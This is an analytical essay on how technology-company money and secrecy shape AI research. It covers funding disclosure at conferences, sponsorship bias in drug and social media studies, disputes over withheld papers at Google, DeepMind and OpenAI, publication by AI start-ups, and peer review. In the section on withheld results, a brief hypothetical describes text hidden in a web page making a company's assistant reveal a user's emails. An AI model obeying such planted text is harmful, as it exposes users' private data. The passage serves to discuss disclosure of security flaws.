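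ICLR has the loosest rules on disclosing funding. Its code of ethics, last reviewed in 2020, requires researchers to consider competing interests, including their funding sources, and to report possible conflicts. But its 2027 author guidelines mention conflicts and sponsorship only as possible topics for an optional ethics statement, whereas a statement on the use of AI is compulsory.

### What the rules miss

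Reviewers generally judge a paper without knowing who paid for it. ICML tells authors to leave acknowledgements and grant numbers out of their submissions, and NeurIPS also bans acknowledgements at that stage. There is a good reason for this, since a grant number can reveal who wrote the paper. But a reviewer assessing a favourable test of a company's model would surely want to know if that company had funded the test. ICML's compromise seems sensible, because the chairs can pass on limited details when they think a conflict matters. It does rely on a few busy people noticing the problem among thousands of submissions. (Reviewers' own conflicts come under separate rules.)

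Public disclosure also comes late, because these rules require a statement only in the paper's final version. By then the preprint may have been online for months. If every conference rejects the paper, the preprint stays online and the statement may never appear.

A three-year limit is reasonable for most purposes, but it excludes older ties that may still affect someone's loyalties. It would also exclude many of the ties Abdalla and colleagues counted, so even if every author followed the NeurIPS rules, the share of papers declaring a tie would still be lower than the share of professors who have one. The rules also depend on authors reporting honestly, which some researchers studying social media have not done.

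Broad rules may instead produce too many disclosures. NeurIPS counts programming support and cloud computing as outside support, so an author who used one of OpenAI's free academic accounts to write code for a paper should probably list OpenAI. If 100,000 researchers hold such accounts, as OpenAI plans, its name could appear on a large share of papers. Readers would then struggle to tell a professor who got free debugging help from one whose laboratory OpenAI funds. Stating the amount and purpose of the support would solve this, but NeurIPS asks only for the source.

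### A public register of financial ties

Abdalla and colleagues propose a central database of all financial relationships between researchers and companies. They compare it to ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identification number. The database would show ties that acknowledgements leave out, and it would replace the patchy information on personal websites. It would also make it much easier to test whether researchers change what they study or conclude after taking company money, because it would record who received money and when.

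A voluntary register would probably have the same gaps as CVs, since people with awkward ties could stay out of it. Some researchers may also object on privacy grounds. Nine people withdrew from the survey even though it published only totals and left out any company with fewer than five authors.

Conferences could make registration compulsory through OpenReview, the website that manages submissions. Every author at NeurIPS and ICLR must already have a profile there. NeurIPS requires authors to list all their affiliations on it, including sabbaticals and one-day-a-week consulting, and makes this history public. It uses the last three years of affiliations to avoid assigning reviewers papers by their colleagues. Adding grants, gifts and computing credits to the profiles would be a much smaller step than building a new database. The accuracy of these records would still depend on researchers'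 honesty, unless companies also had to report what they gave.

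## Does company money change what researchers conclude?

Company money probably does change what researchers conclude about drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) estimates that an antidepressant or antipsychotic looks 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsors the trial than when someone else sponsors the same comparison. Nobody seems to have tried to make a similar estimate for AI, so the case that company money distorts AI research rests on a general argument and on evidence from other fields, the closest being social media research.

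### How honest research can tilt

Companies gain from some findings and lose from others. A firm that sells chatbots to schools, for example, would like research to show that chatbots help pupils learn. Companies also choose which researchers to fund, and those researchers can then do more research and publish more papers. The argument is that this moves published research as a whole towards findings that companies like, even if everyone reports honestly.

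Any of these steps can fail. A company that awarded grants by lottery would add papers without biasing the literature. Company money might not add any papers if professors used it in place of public grants. And if all sound methods gave the same answer, a company would have no favourable method to fund.

Suppose ten honest researchers study a heart drug that does more harm than good. Seven count deaths, which takes years, and find that the drug is dangerous. The other three check whether it steadies the heartbeat, which takes weeks, and find that it works. Each publishes two papers a year, so six of the 20 papers, or 30%, favour the drug. The manufacturer then gives those three enough money to publish eight papers a year each. Now 24 of the 38 papers, or 63%, favour the drug, although nobody has changed a method or hidden a result.

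The tilt can also continue after the grants end. Suppose one of the seven retires, and a newcomer learns from one of the remaining nine, with each researcher's chance of being the teacher proportional to the number of papers they publish. The company's money raises the newcomer's chance of learning the heartbeat method from one in three (6 papers out of 18) to two in three (24 out of 36).

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017), the source of the idea that Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply to technology research, describes something similar in cardiology in the 1980s. In 1979 Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the available drugs could endanger patients. Drug companies preferred to work with researchers who judged the drugs by their effect on the heartbeat. One of them, Joel Morganroth,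 used that method both before and after taking company money. These researchers published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their method became standard. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people.

The money might still have swayed these researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which that was impossible. It has 20 researchers and two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each researcher repeatedly tests whichever treatment looks better to them, shares the results and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their methods differ, so some of them overrate the worse treatment. A company pays for extra trials by those who overrate it by more than a set margin. The more the company paid, the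 less likely the group was to settle on the better treatment. When the researchers' methods did not differ, the company had no effect.

Adding a public funder to the simulation made matters worse if it simply backed the most productive researchers, because company money had helped make them productive. In the heart-drug example, an agency that gave grants to anyone with five papers a year would fund only the three researchers the manufacturer already supported. Public funding helped when the agency ignored work the company had paid for.

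Unlike the simulated researchers, real researchers question each other's methods, and in cardiology they eventually ran the trial that settled the matter. AI researchers can often repeat an experiment within days, so they should catch this kind of error faster than cardiologists did, at least when they have access to the same model.

### The comparison with tobacco

Tobacco companies chose what to fund much more crudely. Abdalla and Abdalla describe the research council these companies set up in 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. By 1986 the council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research that led to nearly 2,600 papers. But company lawyers often chose the projects, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. Most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Some went to studies of other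 possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of this was good science, and the companies pointed to it in court as evidence of their social responsibility.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that by funding research on AI ethics, technology companies can improve their image, gain influence over universities, steer researchers' questions and find sympathetic academics. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among those whose funding they could trace, 52% of all professors and 58% of those who had published on AI ethics had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Including past jobs and support during their studies, 32 of the 33 ethics professors with known histories had some financial tie to these companies.

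These figures don't show that companies were targeting their critics. Of all 83 professors who worked on AI, 48 had received a grant or award, which is also 58%. So companies may just have been funding AI researchers, some of whom also wrote about ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla's 59% figure for papers with company ties comes from only 17 opinion pieces on AI's social implications, published in *Nature* and *Science*.

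The comparison with tobacco works best as a description of incentives. In both cases, companies facing public criticism began paying for research into the effects of their own products. But historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. No comparable collection exists for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that these companies mean to distort research. They also accept that technology has probably done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to establish than a death from lung cancer. However, researchers may need a technology company's permission to study its users, whereas scientists could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission.

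Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because colleagues who read early drafts were defensive and thought peer review would prevent any bias. The comparison may have helped get computer scientists to listen, but it isn't evidence that technology money has had the same effect as tobacco money.

### What drug trials show

Medicine has better evidence because researchers often run many trials on the same question and name their funders. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by an organisation that assesses medical research, combined evidence from 75 papers on drug and device studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a drug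 worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their own results less often. So part of the bias may lie in how researchers describe their results, and this is easy to miss in a review that checks only methods.

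In nutrition the gap looks wider. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies with no industry money to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. Personal ties may matter too. A BMJ study described in Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* found that trials were more likely to have positive results if the lead researcher had financial ties to the drug industry, even after adjusting for who had funded the research.

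These comparisons can mislead because companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. Oostrom got round this by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Wyeth alone, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials prove very little, so Oostrom repeated the comparison across a large set of trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. The 49% figure refers to a drug's average advantage over the other treatments in the same trial.

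Sponsored and unsponsored trials used similar doses and enrolled similar patients. The main difference seems to have been which trials were published, since sponsors published their successes more readily than their failures. Oostrom estimated that including the unpublished trials would shrink the sponsorship effect by between half and nine-tenths, though this depends on strong assumptions about those trials. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials publicly before enrolling patients. Other rules were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

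In Holman and Bruner's simulation, by contrast, researchers publish everything and the bias comes from who gets the money, so registration would do little to reduce it.

### The closest measured case

Social media research is more like AI research, because a few companies own both the product and most of the data about it. Some of the researchers who had written about industrial selection later measured the industry's ties to academics. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for each of the 1,210 authors, looking for jobs at Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, funding from those companies, and papers written with their staff. They confirmed every job and grant in a separate source. They counted only ties within the period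 covered by the journal's competing-interest rules, which was three to five years.

| What the study found | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| An author employed by a company | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| Any company tie visible in the article | 20% |
| Any company tie, including those in public records | 49% |

Fewer than half of the articles with ties disclosed them. Among the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

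The most common tie was an earlier paper with company staff, which many academics may honestly not think of as a competing interest. It is a weaker tie than a grant. But when the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that the public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Only 21% of the authors had a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured ties in company-years, so three years of support from Meta and two from Google would count as five. The top 10% of authors had 79% of all company-years, and one author had 33. Much of this concentration exists because most authors had no ties. If the 21% with ties had shared the company-years equally, the top 10% would still have had nearly half. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie, but the data can't show whether company support made them prominent or companies sought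 them out because they already were.

Prominent researchers also edit and review other people's work. About a third of the 80 academic editors had company ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names were public. None of the published articles disclosed these ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. The estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named.

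The articles with ties also differed in subject. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the research into five groups and found more ties than expected in work on why people share misinformation, and fewer in work on platform dynamics. The other three groups, which included mental health, had about the expected share. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer research that blames users rather than products. But Meta may have supported misinformation research because politicians were demanding action on it, and people who study platform dynamics may need less help from a company.

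The study did not test whether researchers with company ties reached different answers to the same question. One disputed answer came from a joint study with Meta, though it involved the company's control over the experiment more than its money. The joint study reported that Facebook's ordinary news feed reduced people's exposure to misinformation. But Meta had temporarily changed the feed during the experiment to promote more reliable news, and researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian group that studies automated decisions, think this probably explains the result. Meta says it told the researchers about the change at the time. Even if everyone involved was honest, readers would have got the wrong idea of how the feed normally works.

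### The missing study of AI

Research on company funding in AI mostly counts ties or citations. Gnewuch and Ruas, for example, compared how often people cited company-funded and other papers, but not what the papers concluded. Individual cases can't show whether funding changed a conclusion either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy (2025)* criticises an article that called for more evidence before governments regulate AI, because it did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations. Readers should have known about those affiliations, but the five might have held the same views without them.

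Researchers could adapt Oostrom's method to AI research quite easily. Many papers compare the same two models, such as one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on the same task. Researchers could collect these comparisons and check whether each company's model does better when the authors have ties to that company. If authors without ties favoured each model half the time, researchers would need a little over 200 comparisons from authors with ties, and as many from authors without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Cochrane's. The comparisons would have to use the same versions of the models, and researchers would need a way to find unpublished tests.

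Conclusions about the harms of AI would be harder to compare, because papers on the subject rarely address exactly the same question. People who didn't know who funded each paper could rate whether its conclusion helps or hurts the industry. The team could also follow researchers from before their first company grant to some years after it. If the money changes minds, the ratings should become more favorable to the industry after the grant, whereas they should stay the same if companies merely pick people who already agree with them.

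Either study would need a better record of researchers' ties to companies. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* describes a program that extracted financial ties from 2,046 studies of three suspected causes of cancer, but the program can find only the ties that authors disclose. Some AI papers already disclose enough. The checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models (2026)* covers grants, jobs, shares, relatives at AI companies and free access to computing or models. The paper reports that it had no support from AI companies and that a Swiss public grant covered the roughly $70 spent on using models.

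### Other funders and inconvenient findings

Defenders of company funding can fairly reply that every funder wants something. A government or military that hopes to win an AI race may not welcome findings that would slow it down. Oostrom did not measure the effect of government incentives, because it is much easier to tell which drug a company wants to win. *Industry-funded research #4*, a post on the nutrition blog Food Politics, answers that all scientists have opinions they would like to prove right, but they can choose to do without industry money. AI researchers have less choice, because companies supply so much of the equipment.

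A better answer is to have funders whose interests conflict. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was 83% between trials by rival companies and 39% between company trials and independent ones. The rivals' biases ran in opposite directions, so a reader who saw both sets of trials could allow for them. It might similarly help if Google-funded researchers tested OpenAI's models and OpenAI-funded researchers tested Google's. But rivalry doesn't help with questions where all the companies want the same answer, such as whether AI needs stricter regulation. Public money matters most for those questions, even if governments have interests of their own.

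Critics of the companies have funders too. When the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group, attacked Google's payments to academics in 2017, Google objected that its rival Oracle funded the group. As Abdalla and Abdalla point out, that objection accepts that funding can bias research. It also doesn't refute the report. Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* lists 329 papers and says that 216 of them did not acknowledge Google's support, which anyone can check. The academic critics have company ties as well. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, and two of the researchers behind the social media study belong to a centre that has taken money from Microsoft. Both papers disclose these ties.

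Researchers with company money also publish findings their sponsors won't like. The Intercept's *Tech Money Lurks Behind Government Privacy Conference* (2016) reported that some of the work at a US government privacy conference with extensive links to Google reached conclusions the company would probably dispute. In medicine, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 45 of 409 industry-sponsored trials did not favour the sponsor. Company-funded cardiologists also helped to lead the trial that exposed the heart drugs.

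These examples show that companies can't simply buy the conclusions they want, but company money could still tilt conclusions on average. It would help to know what happened to the researchers afterwards. The cardiologist R. A. Winkle had industry funding and was an early enthusiast for the heart drugs. Winkle then noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously. The drug companies cancelled Winkle's contracts.

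## Which results do companies keep to themselves?

AI companies hold back methods that would help their rivals, findings that would embarrass them and results that someone could use to do harm. Their own scientists generally need permission to publish. Companies have less power over outside researchers, but can stop funding work if they dislike the findings. Outsiders often can't tell why a company hasn't published a paper, or whether anyone wrote one. The 65% fall in papers after researchers moved to industry may reflect secrecy or just a different kind of work.

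### Rivals, reputation and safety

Keeping a method secret can make sense even for a company with nothing to hide. Suppose a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on training finds a way to do the same training for 20% less, saving $200 million a year. If it publishes the method, three rivals of the same size save $600 million a year between them, and the laboratory gets little in return except prestige.

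A company may not want to publish embarrassing findings that customers and regulators need, such as a test in which a competitor's model did better or evidence that its chatbot harms some users. Keeping these findings secret protects the company's sales but hurts users.

The safety argument became well known in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Some researchers thought the warning was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

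Commercial and safety motives for withholding results are hard to separate because either one alone would often justify the same omissions. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

Suppose a company scientist discovers that text hidden in a web page can make the company's assistant reveal a user's emails. A paper about this could help attackers, put off customers and show competitors how the assistant works. It might also just be a bad paper. A manager who blocks it to avoid putting off customers can truthfully say that it could help attackers.

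Outsiders can test a company's stated reason for withholding a result by asking whether a narrower restriction would have served the same purpose. A company worried about attackers can fix the flaw and then publish, and one worried about rivals can often publish the result without the details needed to reproduce it. A study of how many jobs AI will replace is of little use to attackers or competitors, so a company that blocks one needs another explanation. But outsiders can only apply this test to withheld papers they have heard of, usually from unhappy employees.

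### Timnit Gebru and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The best-known dispute began at Google in late 2020. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's ethical AI team, had written a paper called *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with other colleagues and two linguists at the University of Washington. The paper warned that ever larger language models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudices from text that nobody has properly examined, and that people may mistake fluent writing for understanding. A "stochastic parrot" strings together likely words without regard to their meaning. Google was already using a language model, BERT, in its search engine.

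Google managers told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and offered to agree on a date to leave if Google would not tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she was fired.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had sought approval only a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Thousands of people inside and outside Google signed a letter of protest. Some Google researchers said that internal review had checked their own papers for confidential material but never for gaps in their coverage of the literature.

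Dean may have been right about the gaps, but authors can add missing references before the final version, and the conference had its own reviewers to judge them, so asking for a withdrawal looks excessive. That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics and had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. This makes it more likely that Google wanted to avoid embarrassment in Gebru's case, though it doesn't prove it.

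The paper appeared in March 2021 and became one of the most widely discussed in the field. Google could not have stopped the Washington authors from publishing their part of it. It could much more easily have stopped a paper written entirely by its own staff, and the public would probably never have heard of it.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could go on publishing. After ChatGPT came out, leading AI companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret, as Semafor reported in early 2024.

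In April 2025 the Financial Times described how Google DeepMind was restricting the publication of its research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals to publish, says *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months.

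DeepMind blocked other papers altogether, including those that contained sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main AI model, or made it look bad in comparisons, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. DeepMind also sometimes stopped papers that revealed weaknesses in other companies' systems, because it didn't want to seem hostile. One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

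DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and had updated its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. ITdaily traces the policy change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory.

The embargo mainly protects methods and puts outsiders at a moderate disadvantage. If the computing power used for the largest language models grows fivefold a year, it grows about 2.2-fold over the six-month embargo. Outsiders still get to read about a technique, but DeepMind may have moved on to a bigger model by then.

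Blocking an unflattering comparison does more damage, because the result may never come out. If companies also avoid exposing each other's weaknesses, outsiders can't rely on competitors to reveal them. A delay would be reasonable, since researchers normally tell the owner of a flawed system first and allow time for repairs, but a fear of looking hostile doesn't justify withholding the result from the public permanently.

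All of these articles repeat the Financial Times's reporting, so they are really one report, based mostly on anonymous sources. Former staff may have grievances, and DeepMind has not published a list of rejected papers that would let others check their claims.

A delay that same spring was easier to verify. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. On 2 April it told Fortune (2025) that the card was forthcoming, but a week later it still hadn't published it. OpenAI had been weeks late with the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool. The companies may simply have been in a hurry, but people were already using both products and needed the information from the start.

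### The departures from OpenAI's economic research team

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message, Cunningham said the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired reported this in December, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises Wired's report. At least one other member of the team had left. Wired's anonymous sources said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred to promote good news, such as a finding that AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

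OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company should not avoid hard subjects, but added that OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as studying it, so people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". That might mean OpenAI should try to solve the problems it finds, or that it should say little about a problem until it has a solution.

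Friedlander's reply doesn't really answer the complaint, because a team can publish more studies every year and still leave out the most worrying ones. But nobody outside OpenAI has seen the disputed findings, which may have been too weak to publish.

Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former political damage-control specialist, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This gives some reason for suspicion, because Lehane's job is to win over governments and he has an obvious interest in what the economists say about unemployment. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

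Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had complained about publishing limits a year earlier. On leaving in October 2024, Brundage said that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that it had become hard to publish on every topic Brundage thought important. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also disbanded Brundage's team, which worked on preparing for very advanced AI, and moved its members elsewhere. Brundage's account is less damning than Cunningham's. A famous company may block a paper that contains nothing embarrassing because journalists will treat one employee's opinion as official policy.

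eWeek contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned that AI could automate a great deal of office work. But David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that suit it. Whether or not Sacks is right, bad news can sometimes help the company that announces it, so Amodei's warnings don't prove that Anthropic publishes everything it finds.

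### How little AI start-ups publish

John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies how science is done, and colleagues tried to measure how much start-ups publish. Their July 2026 preprint covers 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed at some time between 1998 and 2025. The researchers included journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, but only if someone from the company was the first author or the corresponding author, who handles questions about the paper.

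More than half of the companies had never led a paper in this sense, according to China Science Daily's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026) ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). The rest had led 2,077 papers between them, about a third of them preprints. In 2025 the whole group produced roughly one in 1,000 AI papers. The top 5% of companies (about 16) drew more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone drew nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, with about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more qualifying papers.

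In 2015, Ioannidis was among the first to point out publicly that the blood-testing company Theranos, which turned out to be a fraud, had no peer-reviewed research behind its claims. He asks how anyone can know that AI companies' claims are true and repeatable if the companies leave no scientific record.

The preprint's figure of one paper in 1,000 is far below the estimate that about 36% of AI preprints have a company author, partly because the preprint covers only start-ups. That excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft, the companies that publish most. The preprint also leaves out papers led by a university team with help from a start-up's scientists.

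The count also misses technical reports, blog posts, code and model weights (a model's trained parameters). Suppose one start-up puts a model's weights, its training code and a 60-page report on its own website, while another posts a four-page preprint with no code. The first scores zero and the second scores one, although the first has given other researchers far more to work with. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts such releases, made a similar point in China Science Daily, saying that what matters is whether a company releases enough for others to check its results and build on them.

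Whether outsiders can reproduce a result is a better standard than counting papers, but many blog posts would fail it too. A company can announce a benchmark score in a blog post and release nothing that would let anyone reproduce it.

A company with no papers isn't necessarily withholding results. Many of the 317 may sell products built on other companies' models and have no research to report. OpenAI's large share of citations includes those to papers from its early years, so it is weak evidence of how open the company is now.

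### Why drug companies can afford to publish

AI companies have less to gain from publishing than drug companies do. Nur Ahmed, who led the 2023 study of industry's growing influence, says in the same article that a drug company can patent the findings it publishes, while an AI company often gains little from disclosing a technical advance.

A drug patent typically covers a particular molecule. Anyone who sells a copy has to list its ingredients, so the patent's owner can spot the copy and sue. The owner can publish its trials, which it needs anyway to convince regulators and doctors, and remain the only seller until the patent expires.

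A training method is much harder to protect. A competitor can use it inside a data centre where nobody else can see, or change it enough to avoid the patent. Patents often take years to obtain, and by then the method may be out of date. Mohamed Abdalla points out that Google patented parts of the transformer but nobody pays Google to use the transformer, even though rival products such as ChatGPT depend on it.

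Patents can't be the whole explanation, though. An earlier study found few peer-reviewed papers from highly valued health start-ups, and Healthcare Dive reports that smaller ones may have published even less. Intarcia Therapeutics, valued at $5.5 billion, had published six papers on its main diabetes treatment, none with more than 50 citations. So start-ups may publish little in any industry, at least until regulators or customers demand evidence. The researchers argued that showing data privately to investors or regulators was no substitute for letting other scientists examine it, though they didn't want start-ups to spend excessive resources on papers.

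Publishing helps AI companies recruit researchers. Researchers need papers to get their next job, and one told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was a "career killer". Some will accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, so a company that keeps its results secret may have to pay more.

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports hiring figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI careers. In early 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only two. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's tougher publication rules may have contributed to both declines.

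The timing is consistent with staff leaving over limits on publishing, but current and former staff also mentioned low morale and better offers elsewhere. Their destinations fit that explanation less well. Of those who left in the latest year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and OpenAI at least has faced similar complaints about publishing. Someone who cared mainly about writing papers would have had better places to go. The freedom to publish probably still helps companies recruit, but money and shares in a company about to go public seem to matter more.

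### When secrecy is worth the cost

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian start-up that makes AI tools for science, told The Next Web that DeepMind's rules marked the end of an era of openness. Abildgaard doubted that DeepMind would now release something as important as AlphaFold so readily. Iris.ai has an interest in openness because it benefits from other people's published research. But there was already some evidence for the worry. DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code until November, so biologists couldn't properly check the results for six months.

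Secrecy about methods also wastes effort, because several laboratories pay to discover the same thing. Academics with little computing power suffer most, since they can't afford to repeat an expensive experiment just to learn that it fails.

However, a company may not pay for an expensive experiment if everyone else gets the result for free. Publication can also speed up work that people would prefer to slow down. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks research could lead to models with serious social and safety problems sooner, whether companies publish it or keep it secret. If so, whether openness or secrecy is safer depends on the research.

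The case for secrecy is strongest for a working method of attack, which a company can share privately with those who can defend against it. The case is fairly strong for training methods. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so other companies evidently learn or rediscover much of what they need. The case is weakest for what companies know about the effects of products already on sale, because users bear the risk and outsiders often can't repeat the research without the company's data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a study that found the industry was withholding key information as its economic importance reached a new high.

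### Will academics start hiding their ideas?

In mathematics, companies have been publishing answers faster than many mathematicians would like. On 7 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a result on the Euler equations, which describe how fluids flow without friction. The next day, according to *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026), OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Buckmaster argues that the profession now has a duty to protect young researchers' ideas.

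On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, wrote on Mastodon that AI had made good problems scarcer than solutions. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Tao worries that mathematicians may therefore stop sharing promising research directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

Suppose a doctoral student describes a new approach to an old problem at a workshop, expecting to spend two years on it. Someone in the audience gives the idea to a team of AI agents, which finds a proof over the weekend. The student loses a thesis, everyone else may lose the concepts the student would have developed along the way, and the next student with an idea will probably not share it.

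Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They complained that companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. For them, a solved problem matters mainly as a sign that people understand something new. The Association for Human Mathematics went further in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), saying that nobody in mathematics had asked for this work and that an advisory group had told companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models.

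Nobody seems to have measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive, and some incentives favor openness. Someone with a finished proof now has more reason to post it at once, before a model finds another. Hiding an unfinished idea is also risky, because a company may reach it independently. But if people do stop talking about unfinished work, students without well-connected supervisors will suffer most, since they depend on public talks to learn what is worth trying.

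Tao also complains that companies won't disclose their failures or how they reached their solutions. If a company tries 500 open problems and announces ten solutions, a student choosing a thesis topic would like to know which 490 the model couldn't solve. The successes are also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A company could publish the list of failures without revealing anything about how it trained the model.

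## Who judges research, in peer review and on benchmarks?

Conferences judge papers through peer review, and company employees serve as reviewers, chairs and organisers. Most people judge models by benchmark scores, and AI companies have paid for one well-known benchmark and had unequal access to another.

It is hard to say how much influence over peer review this gives companies. The official NeurIPS and ICLR figures for 2025 and 2026 give some detail on submissions and reviewers, but not on where the reviewers work.

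### How a paper gets accepted

NeurIPS received 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 24.5% of them, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

Authors submit a paper without their names on it. Reviewers can bid for papers they want to read, and software matches papers with reviewers, excluding anyone with a declared conflict of interest. Under NeurIPS's 2026 rules, each reviewer scores the paper from 1 to 6. An area chair, usually a more experienced researcher, then tells the authors which criticisms matter most. The authors can reply but can't revise the paper. After a private discussion with the reviewers, the area chair recommends a decision, and senior area chairs and programme chairs check it.

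NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* tells area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". In 2025 each handled about 13 papers. Some area chairs persuaded the conference to accept papers that reviewers disliked, while others found problems the reviewers had missed and got high-scoring papers rejected.

Peer review also depends heavily on luck. In 2021 NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. With so many close decisions, a slight preference for company papers could change which papers are accepted, and the randomness would make that preference hard to detect.

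NeurIPS says it may also have to rely on less experienced reviewers as it grows. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues found reviewers' confidence in their own reviews has fallen since 2017. Unsure reviewers may be more inclined to trust a huge experiment or a famous laboratory, though this is conjecture.

### Where the judges work

Most reviewers are probably also authors. By ICLR's count, about 80% of submissions to its 2026 conference had at least one author on the reviewing committee. If reviewers are as likely as AI preprint authors to work for companies, between 18% and 30% of them do. This is a rough guess, because the preprint figures are uncertain and conferences prefer reviewers with some experience.

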